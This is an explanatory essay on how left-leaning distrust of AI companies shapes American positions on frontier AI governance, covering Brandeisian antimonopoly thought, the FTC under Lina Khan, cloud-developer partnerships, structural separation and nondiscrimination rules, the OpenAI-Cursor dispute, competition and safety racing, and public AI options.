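# How the Left's Distrust of AI Companies Shapes Its Positions on Frontier AI Governance

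## Why the left distrusts AI companies

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that guide the development and use of the most capable AI systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In the United States, a handful of companies build nearly all of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. On the American left, from center-left Democrats to democratic socialists, arguments about the models quickly turn to the companies that build them. In November 2026, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions on AI after the news site Axios described safety alarms inside the laboratories, as Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.

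Much of this reaction starts from the anti-corporate prior, which predates any particular alarm. It is the assumption that large companies will use power for private gain unless an outside force stops them. In probability theory, a prior is what a person believes before looking at the evidence in the case at hand, and new evidence can strengthen or weaken that belief. Few people on the left use the term, but some state the idea bluntly. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project (2026) lists among its writings an essay titled "Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry", which describes AI in its present form as "oligarchy-enriching" and "worker-immiserating". Distrust that strong clearly favors some constraint on the companies. It is much less clear which policies follow from distrust alone and which also require premises about, for example, how dangerous AI is or how well the government would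 use new powers.

### How distrust becomes policy

Distrust of AI companies leads most directly to the claim that self-regulation fails. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord under which each company should set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee hear reports of problems. Trump said he thought it was "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *As Dangerous As It Is Absurd* (2026). The reasoning behind her reply is that safeguards cost money or delay products, so a company that works for its shareholders will keep a safeguard while the burden is small and drop it when a rival pulls ahead. Under a voluntary accord, no outsider can make the company keep it. Defenders of voluntary commitments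 answer that reputation and the threat of lawsuits make restraint profitable. They sometimes do, but mostly after the harm has become public.

This distrust extends to rules that companies endorse. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a framework by the AI Now Institute, a research group, and two advocacy organizations, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), accuses industry leaders of calling for regulation in public while lobbying against accountability in private. It argues that the rules they embrace involve slow processes and complicated regimes that are hard to enforce, and leave the burden on people who have already been harmed. In *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of AI Now said, for example, that OpenAI had asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence, or of models above some threshold, which exempted everything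 it was then selling.

Treating a company's support for a rule as evidence against it makes sense only if companies back weak or self-serving rules more readily than good ones. That is a reasonable guess in general, but a company may also support a strict rule that serves the public because a rival's accident would hurt the whole industry. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI asked for more government oversight while Trump led the opposition to it, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. Opposing whatever the companies requested would have meant siding with Trump. Progressives mostly said instead that the companies had asked for too little. Representative Ro Khanna of California complained that Amodei "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a ban on AI that improves itself, along with criminal penalties,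 according to Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes*. A company's endorsement is therefore a reason to read a bill closely, but it isn't enough to decide how to vote on it.

Ownership matters as much as conduct, the argument goes, because rules about conduct forbid particular acts but leave the owner to decide what to build, whom to sell it to and where the profits go. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also argues that humanity deserves a share of the wealth because the companies built their models from its collective knowledge. His sovereign wealth fund would take half the stock of the largest AI companies and give the public votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. But expecting private owners to misuse power is not enough to justify this plan, because a public owner might do no better. A fund that holds half of OpenAI also gains when OpenAI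 grows, which gives the government a reason to regulate it less strictly.

### Brandeis and the social-media years

The American version of this distrust draws on Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who attacked the great banks before he joined the Supreme Court in 1916. *Other People's Money* (Brandeis, 1913) described how investment bankers such as J. P. Morgan sat on the boards of railroads that issued bonds and also controlled the insurers and banks that bought those bonds, which put the same man on both sides of the trade. Brandeis thought each of these functions was useful when separate people performed it, and dangerous when the same people performed them all. He opened the chapter on this with a warning from Woodrow Wilson that a few men in control of credit would choke economic freedom "even if their actions be honest". The objection was to the position these bankers held, so replacing a bad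 banker with a good one would not answer it.

Twenty years later he extended his economic argument to politics. Florida charged shops a yearly license fee that began at $5 for a single store and rose with the size of the chain. The Supreme Court struck the law down, but Brandeis (1933), in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis*, would have upheld it. He noted that some 200 corporations directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth, and that companies of that size were "sometimes able to dominate the state". He argued that a business could harm the community through its size, even without a monopoly.

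Critics think Brandeis began from a caricature of big companies. *Brandeis Was Not a Populist* (2022), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objects that he believed companies could become big only by cheating and wanted to be big only to exploit monopoly power. An honest and efficient giant would refute that belief. But his 1933 argument survives the objection because it concerns what a company's size allows it to do, however the company grew. Breaking up efficient companies may still leave a country paying more for worse products, and Brandeis's modern followers have to say how much of that they would accept, since the 1933 argument doesn't settle it.

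Social media persuaded a new generation of the old argument. Accountable Tech's introduction to the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) describes the companies racing to build AI as "surveillance giants" that already act as gatekeepers of information and commerce. West and her colleagues conclude from the platform years that lawmakers mistook technical progress for social progress and waited too long to act. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* blames a business model in which companies need ever more data to train their models, and so have an incentive to keep people online regardless of the effect on them. The analogy with social media fits Meta and Google best, because they ran the platforms and now build the models. Applied to younger companies, it is a prediction based on similar incentives, so it depends more on prior beliefs about how companies behave.

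Voters do not apply the assumption evenly across AI companies. In a reputation survey by Axios (2026) and the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point, and it ranked 15th of 100 well-known brands, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier that year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The poll does not prove that this dispute improved Anthropic's standing with Democrats, but a purely structural distrust would not depend on whether a company had opposed Trump.

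### Where the power sits

Brandeis's successors have mapped the AI industry as he mapped the money trust. The AI stack is the set of layers an AI product depends on: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Ganesh Sitaraman examines each layer in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written in early 2025. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the industry relies on one Dutch firm, ASML, for essential chipmaking equipment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google share the cloud layer, the computing centers where developers train and run models. Sitaraman finds the model layer more competitive, and the application layer more competitive still. The evidence of monopoly is therefore stronger in hardware and cloud computing than among the chatbot companies that attract most of the anger.

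Sitaraman proposes the antimonopoly approach, which governs an industry by limiting concentrated private power through antitrust cases, market-structure rules and public provision. One market-structure rule is structural separation, which bars a company from operating in two linked lines of business. A cloud company that also sells its own models can favor them over a customer's, much as Morgan's bankers sold bonds to themselves. Separation removes both the incentive and the ability to do this. Sitaraman also wants a public option for cloud computing, which is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones. This is one form of public AI, the wider term for AI infrastructure, data or models that public bodies provide, own or govern.

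### Five currents

People on the left who distrust AI companies disagree about what they fear and whom they would trust with the power they want to take from the companies. Five schools of thought matter most, and many people belong to more than one.

Antimonopoly liberals, or neo-Brandeisians, fear concentrated economic power itself. An American Bar Association article describes their aim as stopping oligarchy in politics and the exploitation of workers, small suppliers and consumers in the economy. Lambert and Cooper (2024) quote Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, on the need for a "democratic distribution of power and opportunity". Neo-Brandeisians trust antitrust enforcers and courts, and they trust markets as long as no single company controls access to them.

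Democratic socialists fear private ownership, so they would see ten profit-seeking laboratories as little better than three. They disagree about the alternative, as three articles in the magazine Jacobin showed in the summer of 2026, after Sanders announced his fund. *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites can keep control of a publicly owned industry. *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) would place the technology in purpose trusts, which hold property for a stated aim, so that several visions of AI could coexist. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects nationalization altogether, arguing that AI is a weapon for cheapening labor whoever owns it.

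Unions share a version of that last fear, though they tend to locate it in the workplace. They often distrust the hospital chain or film studio that buys an AI system, and breaking up Google would do little for its staff. Unions trust workers' own organization and contracts they can enforce. Public ownership might help them indirectly. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that a financial cushion from an AI tax would give workers more bargaining power.

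Civil-rights and AI-ethics groups worry about people who have little chance to contest an AI system's use on them, such as a job applicant whom a screening program rejects. They trust legal duties that a victim or an agency can enforce, so the *Zero Trust* framework starts with vigorous enforcement of existing laws. Some also criticize the industry's structure. AI Now's *Artificial Power* argues that the field's faith in ever larger models benefits the few companies that own the necessary computers.

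Center-left policy institutes worry that the government knows too little about AI to regulate it and must hire the companies to explain it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, has proposed a US AI Service of in-house experts to advise regulators and help agencies buy technology. In the Accelerator's *New Poll* (2023), 77 percent of 1,006 respondents liked the idea of such a team, though a sponsor's poll on its own proposal warrants some caution. This group trusts civil servants and is the friendliest to business. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025), for example, urged Congress to support startups and public research as well as deal with AI's harms.

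### Trust in the state

The policies that people who distrust AI companies support also depend on how far they trust the government. Those who trust it will be comfortable with an agency that grants permission or a public fund that owns shares. Those who distrust it too will prefer measures that no official has to administer from day to day, such as private lawsuits or a flat ban on owning two layers of the stack.

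Among Democrats this variable has moved a long way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

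The figures include people who lean toward each party, and the 2026 survey covered 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). The obvious explanation for the 20-point jump is that the presidency changed hands between the two surveys, though this can't be confirmed from the figures. By 2026 more Democrats lacked confidence in the regulator than in the companies.

Most Democrats still want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March of that year, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans held this view. Since more than half of Democrats want more regulation and 74 percent doubt the government's ability to provide it, at least about a quarter must hold both views, assuming the two surveys describe roughly the same people.

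Wanting an agency to have power is consistent with distrusting the people who run it. A voter can want the Food and Drug Administration to have the power to refuse a drug and still think its present commissioner is a disgrace. Legal authority outlasts the people who exercise it, and a legislature can plan for bad officeholders by fixing standards in the statute or letting courts review decisions. But a new agency starts under whoever is in office, so an AI agency created in 2026 would have begun under Trump.

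Brandeis considered bigness a curse in government as well as in business, and *How Much Brandeis Do the Neo-Brandeisians Want?* raises the question of whether his followers will share that view. The question became concrete in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, where a private company's own rules restricted government uses of AI that many on the left dread. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* concludes that neither is sufficient and calls for an independent layer of public-interest oversight.

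### Licensing and open weights

Distrust of AI companies gives the left reasons both to support and to oppose two policies in particular, licensing and premarket approval. Licensing requires a company, model or use to have government permission before it may operate. Premarket approval is a stricter form in which the developer must show that a product is safe, and often effective, before release. Both let the state stop a company before it does harm, which should appeal to anyone who expects harm. But both also risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is meant to regulate. An established company can afford lawyers and tests that a newcomer may not be able to afford.

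Oklahoma required a license to sell ice and restricted entry where the existing supply was adequate. When Liebmann challenged the law, the Supreme Court sided with him, but Brandeis dissented and defended the state's freedom to experiment, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Urofsky (2014), in *Introduction*, notes that this puzzled Brandeis's admirers, since the law seemed to foster the monopoly he had fought. Brandeis would also have upheld Florida's license fees, which burdened large companies, whereas Oklahoma's licenses protected existing ones. He came to both positions largely because he thought judges should leave such choices to the states, not because he hated monopoly.

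The same split appeared in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future) and Amodei proposed that the leading companies coordinate to slow down. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) treated the proposal as an attempt to form a cartel, suspected that the companies' finances explained their sudden caution, and recommended using existing laws. Eight days later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued rules, and require federal approval before deployment (Associated Press, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Both camps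 assume that AI companies act in their own interest, but they disagree about whether to believe the warnings and whether existing laws would be adequate if the warnings were true.

The left is also divided over open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, others can download, run and modify the model, although the training data and code may stay closed. Publication reduces one company's control over models and lets a university or a city government work without that company's permission. However, it doesn't change who controls the chips and the cloud, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. People who fear monopoly above all will probably want the weights published, while those who fear what a careless company might release will want a regulator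 to examine them first.

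## Antitrust and the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan

The neo-Brandeisians were able to test their ideas in government from June 2021 to January 2025, when Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agency enforces American antitrust law alongside the Justice Department and also protects consumers. Khan set out her view of AI in a New York Times essay in May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT appeared. She wrote that a handful of businesses already controlled the "necessary raw materials", meaning cloud services, computing power and large stores of data. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, summarized her warning that these companies could come to dominate AI as Google, Meta and Apple had the internet.

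Khan drew her model for avoiding this from older cases. The government sued IBM in 1969, when the company had 70 percent of the computer market. Under that pressure, IBM began selling software separately from its machines, a change Khan credited with trillions of dollars of growth. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and a 1982 settlement forced the company to give up its local telephone businesses. Bove cites a study that found telecommunications patents rose 19 percent between 1981 and 1990, after years of little or no growth.

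Both cases suggest that changing an industry's structure can make room for new companies, but they are weaker evidence that lawsuits are a good way to change it. The AT&T case took eight years to settle, and the government dropped the IBM case after 13. An AI company can be founded and become dominant in less time than that.

### From chips to models

The raw materials Khan referred to are in the lower layers of the AI stack. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) reports market shares for those layers. Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics processors that AI developers use, according to estimates from 2023. TSMC had 58.5 percent of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, and Samsung was second with 15.8 percent. In cloud computing, Amazon had more than 30 percent of the market, Microsoft about 20 percent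 and Google somewhat less. These shares are several years old, but the costs behind them remain. A single ASML chipmaking machine sold for up to $200 million, and few companies can pay for a worldwide network of data centers.

Software strengthens Nvidia's position. Developers program its chips with CUDA, a platform that works only with Nvidia's chips and had about four million users by May 2023, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips, but they rent them out through their clouds instead of selling them. A developer who avoids Nvidia's chips may therefore become more dependent on a cloud company.

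When chips are scarce, sellers also help determine who can build a large model by choosing which customers to supply. Narechania and Sitaraman cite TSMC, which prioritized Apple's orders over those for other kinds of chips during a shortage. They concede that ASML has not obviously abused its position.

A cloud company can similarly turn its control of the cloud into control of models, without buying a developer. Moving to another cloud is expensive because engineers have to rebuild parts of the product and some providers charge a fee to take data out. Some businesses have said that a 20 percent discount would not persuade them to switch. A provider can raise prices when its customers are this reluctant to leave. If it also sells its own models, it can give its own team the newest chips first, or watch which customers are growing and copy them.

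The same conflict recurs one layer up. OpenAI sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. It also sells applications that compete with the ones its customers build.

These arguments concern what companies can do and would profit from doing. Most of the misconduct that Narechania and Sitaraman describe comes from railroads, telephone companies and internet platforms, and they predict that it will spread to AI. The FTC under Khan had the legal power to investigate whether it was spreading.

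### Khan's record

Khan's clearest victory in this area was over Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, including Nvidia's competitors. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use its ownership of designs its rivals needed to hold them back. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, before a trial, so the case left no ruling for the FTC to use later.

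The big AI deals that followed were harder to challenge because they were not takeovers. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study. Khan said the study would show whether such investments "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition".

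The staff report came out on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. It put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion, a total of $24.3 billion. The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies received large equity stakes and some rights to share revenue in return, though Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Some agreements also gave the investor consultation rights or exclusive or preferential treatment. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one director had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

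The agreements required the developers to spend a large portion of each investment on the investor's own cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer has to spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor gets the full stake and a large customer for $1 billion plus the cost of running the servers. A smaller cloud company that wants the developer's business would have to match the investment as well as the price.

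The staff also identified three risks to watch: the partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies confidential information, such as a partner's methods, finances and customer numbers. The last risk is serious because all three cloud companies also develop their own models, as the FTC's technologists noted when they released the report.

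Khan's summary was firmer than the staff's. She said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The staff wrote that the partnerships "could" have such effects, and that they had not assessed whether anyone broke the law. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called the result a "nothing-burger". Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to its list of things to watch. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and he told readers to skip the list or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

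He was right that the study did not prove harm. Anthropic had two competing cloud companies as investors, which probably gave it more freedom than a developer with only one. British regulators had opened and then closed inquiries into both partnerships. But the contracts showed that each cloud company had a financial interest in a competitor and could see information about its business. Outsiders had previously had to guess at this from press releases.

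The report also gives a reason to think merger law misses a lot. An earlier FTC study, which started under Khan's Republican predecessor, found that five large technology companies had made 616 acquisitions they did not have to report to the government in advance. More recently, companies have found ways to get much of what a takeover provides without buying the other company. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google each made a deal with an AI startup (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, respectively) in which the larger company hired leading staff and licensed the technology while the startup stayed legally independent.

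### The limits of suing

Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust suits would be too weak even with a determined enforcer, because the Supreme Court has narrowed the law over the past forty years. Predatory pricing, for example, means selling below cost to drive out a rival and then raising prices. A plaintiff has to show that the company would probably earn back its losses, and the Court has doubted that such schemes happen often. Predatory pricing would be especially hard to prove in AI, because a company that loses money on each subscription may be planning to drive out its rivals or may just be young and trying to grow.

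In a price squeeze, a company charges its rivals a high price for something they need while selling its own competing product cheaply. For example, a cloud company might charge an outside developer $8 for the computing power each subscriber uses and sell its own chatbot for $9. A developer that matches that price has $1 per subscriber left to pay for everything else, and will probably fail even if its product is better. Internet providers that bought wholesale access from AT&T accused it of a price squeeze. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against them because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals, and therefore no duty to offer them a price they could survive on.

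That ruling rests on the wider principle that a company may usually refuse to deal with a competitor. Lower courts have recognized an exception for an "essential facility", which is something that a monopolist controls and could reasonably share, and that competitors cannot duplicate. In a 2004 case involving Verizon, the Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected this exception, but warned that forced sharing could discourage investment. That concern applies to AI too, since a company has less reason to build a $10 billion data center if its rivals can use it on the same terms. Narechania and Sitaraman would address it as utility regulators do, by letting the owner charge enough to earn a reasonable return.

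Antitrust enforcement is also slow. An agency has to bring cases one company at a time, before judges who may know little about the technology, and by the time a case ends the market may have changed beyond repair. Private companies can sue too, but a startup will hesitate to sue its own cloud provider.

The FTC's case against Meta shows how much delay can matter. The agency sued in December 2020, before Khan's appointment, over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed. For antimonopolists, the ruling came 13 years after the most important purchase, Instagram. Meta's defenders can reply that new competitors arrived without the government's help, and that this is a reason to be patient with AI as well.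 Both readings fit the facts, but patience is riskier in AI, where newcomers have to rent computing power from the companies they hope to displace.

Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore have the government write rules in advance and use lawsuits as a supplement. Their comparison is a little generous to regulators, because it sets real courts, with all their precedents, against an idealized agency that is expert, flexible and responsive to the public. Real agencies change leadership after elections, and the same courts can strike down their rules.

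### After Khan

President Trump made Ferguson chair of the FTC three days after the staff report appeared. The agency kept pursuing some of Khan's concerns after she left because Ferguson partly shared them. In his statement on the report, Ferguson warned against a headlong rush to regulate AI, but he also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not "control AI innovators" to protect themselves from competition. Under him, the FTC took the Meta case to trial. According to press reports in 2025, it also continued an investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses, that had begun in Khan's last months.

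The FTC's other work on AI has focused more on users' safety. In September 2025 the agency used its section 6(b) power to question seven companies about companion chatbots, especially for children and teenagers. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. That investigation appears to concern safety more than market power, so it doesn't continue Khan's study of who controls the inputs.

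Khan has continued to argue for competition. In another New York Times essay, in February 2025, she discussed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just caused American technology stocks to fall. She argued that the United States had made its tech giants complacent by protecting them as national champions, and that competition at home was the best way to stay ahead. This was also an argument for moving faster, which matters for the objections below.

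### Rules in advance

Narechania and Sitaraman take their proposed rules from the law of railroads, telephones and other utilities. Structural separation would have the largest effect. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, to keep them from favoring their own freight. A similar rule for AI would make Google choose between its cloud and its Gemini models. If the rule covered partial stakes, as the railroad law did, Amazon and Google would also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI.

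A nondiscrimination rule would leave the companies intact but require them to treat outside customers like their own divisions, usually at published prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to change providers. Telephone companies, for example, must let customers keep their numbers when they switch, and a common API could let a developer replace one company's model with another's without rewriting its product.

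| Rule for a cloud company | What an outside AI developer would gain | What the cloud company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | A supplier that does not sell competing models | Charge high prices or favor one customer over another |
| Nondiscrimination | The same prices, terms and place in the queue as the supplier's own model team | Own a rival model business and hide small favors to it |
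| Interoperability | A cheap way to move its data and software to another cloud | Favor its own models, at the risk of losing customers |

Separation is the easiest of these policies to enforce, because a regulator only needs to know which businesses a company owns. To enforce nondiscrimination, it has to examine prices, delivery times and technical support, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to make them. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider nondiscrimination alone second best. But separation leaves a cloud company free to overcharge everyone, so they would combine the two in some cases. A public cloud would add outside pressure by giving developers another supplier.

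Separation would also do more harm if it were a mistake. Chips, data centers and models may work better when one company designs them together, and cloud companies funded much of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman partly accept this argument and would not separate chips from cloud computing for now, because the benefits of combining them are uncertain. They are more confident about separating the cloud from models, although combining those could have similar benefits.

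### OpenAI and Cursor

An episode in August 2026 shows why these rules matter. Cursor is a popular program for writing software with AI that lets users choose among models from several companies. OpenAI supplied some of those models while selling a competing product, Codex. In June SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI in February, announced it would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, and it completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia reported. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026).

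On August 28 OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Until then, Cursor would get no future models, including the forthcoming Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

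*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research company IDC, describes the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthens Codex. OpenAI may have had more than one motive. Cursor would have trouble proving the competitive one in an antitrust case, and proving it might not be enough to win. The Supreme Court once held a ski company liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival, but that company was a monopolist, whereas OpenAI competes with Anthropic, Google and xAI itself.

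Under a nondiscrimination rule for models, Cursor would not have to prove a motive. OpenAI would have to sell to any customer that accepted its published terms, so it could not cancel solely because of a new owner. Cursor would keep its access at the same price as similar customers and get Astra on the terms OpenAI set for other coding products. A strict version of the rule would count Codex as one of those products, so Cursor could complain to the regulator if Codex got a new model three months early or paid less for it.

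OpenAI could still refuse customers who broke the rules. The regulator would have to decide whether violations by Musk's other companies counted against Cursor, which OpenAI praised and did not accuse of anything. A sensible rule would probably let OpenAI demand audits or extra safeguards from a customer with such an owner, and cut it off after a proven violation. The rule would also have to allow safety restrictions on a powerful model, as long as OpenAI applied them to everyone who posed the same risk. The regulator would also need to examine the terms themselves, because a ban on using a model's answers to train a competing model protects the company's market position as well as its investment.

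Cursor is an awkward case for antimonopolists for two reasons. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access key, as IDC notes, so the harm is smaller than a complete shutoff would cause. And a nondiscrimination rule would have protected SpaceX, which was worth $2.64 trillion in June, from OpenAI, a smaller company. Anyone who judges the dispute by which company is more powerful might side with OpenAI. The rule would still be worth having for a startup that faces the same treatment next year without Musk's money, but it would have to apply to Musk as well.

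### Would more competition make AI less safe?

Critics who worry about catastrophic accidents object that antitrust enforcement would make a dangerous race worse by adding competitors. A laboratory that spends a month on extra tests gives its rivals a month to catch up. Suppose each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of overtaking it in that month. The risk of losing the lead is then 10 percent with one rival, 19 percent with two and 61 percent with nine. The tests are equally valuable in each case, but they become much harder to justify to investors as rivals are added. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed a formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that additional teams can increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill in determining who wins.

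Khan's essay on DeepSeek makes this concern harder to dismiss, because she praised competition for making American companies faster. Narechania and Sitaraman also promise more innovation, but mostly in applications, which is less worrying than a rush to build the most powerful models. Still, a rule that gives every developer equal access to computing power would help new frontier laboratories as well as companies that make applications such as tax software.

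Antimonopolists can answer that the race is happening under the present oligopoly. The cloud companies pay for much of it out of the large profits they earn elsewhere. If separation cut off that money, there might be more companies with less to spend on each new model. This is plausible but uncertain, since OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the same amount from other investors. Lower spending on models would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that separation would help innovation, unless the innovation does move to applications.

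They can also question whether a monopolist would be more careful. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a cancer-diagnosis program with no serious competitors, whose owner can spend less on accuracy because hospitals have no good alternative. Competition helps in that case because hospitals care about accuracy and can compare products, but it helps much less when the risk falls on people who never bought the product. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be customers. Neither a monopolist nor a company with competitors would pay for all the damage, so preventing such harm requires a law that applies to every company.

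The best antimonopoly reply applies Brandeis's political argument to AI. A company that dominated the industry would be well placed to block safety rules or write them to suit itself. On this view, breaking up power makes it easier to pass safety rules, and the rules stop companies from competing by cutting corners. But Congress could open the market years before it passes a safety law, and during those years competition would push companies to cut corners, as the critics argue. Having fewer companies also makes oversight easier, since an agency can inspect three laboratories more thoroughly than thirty. A law that limited who could enter the industry would slow the race more directly, but it would protect the companies already in it.

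### Agreements to slow down

A related objection is that antitrust law stops companies from ending the race themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to bare agreements among competitors to limit output. A promise by the leading laboratories not to train larger models for six months could look like one, and a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

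Antimonopolists have good reasons to keep that principle. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In the same tradition, Wimbish and Dayen suspected that Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown was an attempt to form a cartel.

Antitrust law leaves more room than the objection suggests. A laboratory can pause on its own. Laboratories can generally share safety research or develop common tests, since courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. They can also lobby together for a law that makes everyone pause, and obeying that law would not be a conspiracy. A private agreement to stop would be legally risky, but people who distrust the companies would not want to rely on one anyway, since the companies would set the terms and could change them when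 it suited them. These critics can support a pause ordered by the government, as Sanders and Casar have proposed, without weakening antitrust law.

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and give the participants a defense against antitrust claims. As a middle course, Congress could create something similar for AI safety. An antimonopolist would want the agreement to be public and limited to specified risks, with no discussion of prices or customers and an end date that the companies could not extend by themselves. An agreement that slowed only its members would be less suspect, because they would be giving up an advantage by letting others catch up, which cartels rarely do. If the members also asked the government to stop newcomers, the suspicion of a cartel would be much stronger, although a real danger might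 require stopping newcomers too.

The objection is strongest when the danger is near and the government refuses to act. Someone who believed both were true in September 2026, when Trump opposed new controls, could reasonably have preferred a private agreement among distrusted companies to no agreement.

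## Public AI and the public option

Antitrust suits and market-structure rules limit what private companies can do with their power. Public AI proposals come from the same distrust of AI companies, but they would have public bodies build or own part of the technology. Many Americans first heard the phrase "public option" in 2009, when Democrats proposed a government health plan to compete with private insurers, though Congress left it out of the Affordable Care Act. The idea goes back at least to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt said that government power dams would give the country a "yardstick" for judging private electricity rates. A year later Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which still sells power.

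### How a public option works on private companies

A public option gives customers an alternative to private companies and helps the government learn what a service costs to provide. Suppose a veterans' agency wants a system that sorts disability claims, and the only company offering one charges $14 million a year. An agency without engineers has to pay that or go without. If its own staff could build and run an adequate system for $10 million, the company would have to bid close to that, and the staff would know whether the bid was inflated. The agency might then get a lower price without ever building the system.

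In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal apply this reasoning to government contracts. They argue that a public option adds competition even if only the government can use it, because agencies can bring work in-house when the market's offers are poor. They also expect an agency with its own experts to write better contracts and catch bad products sooner.

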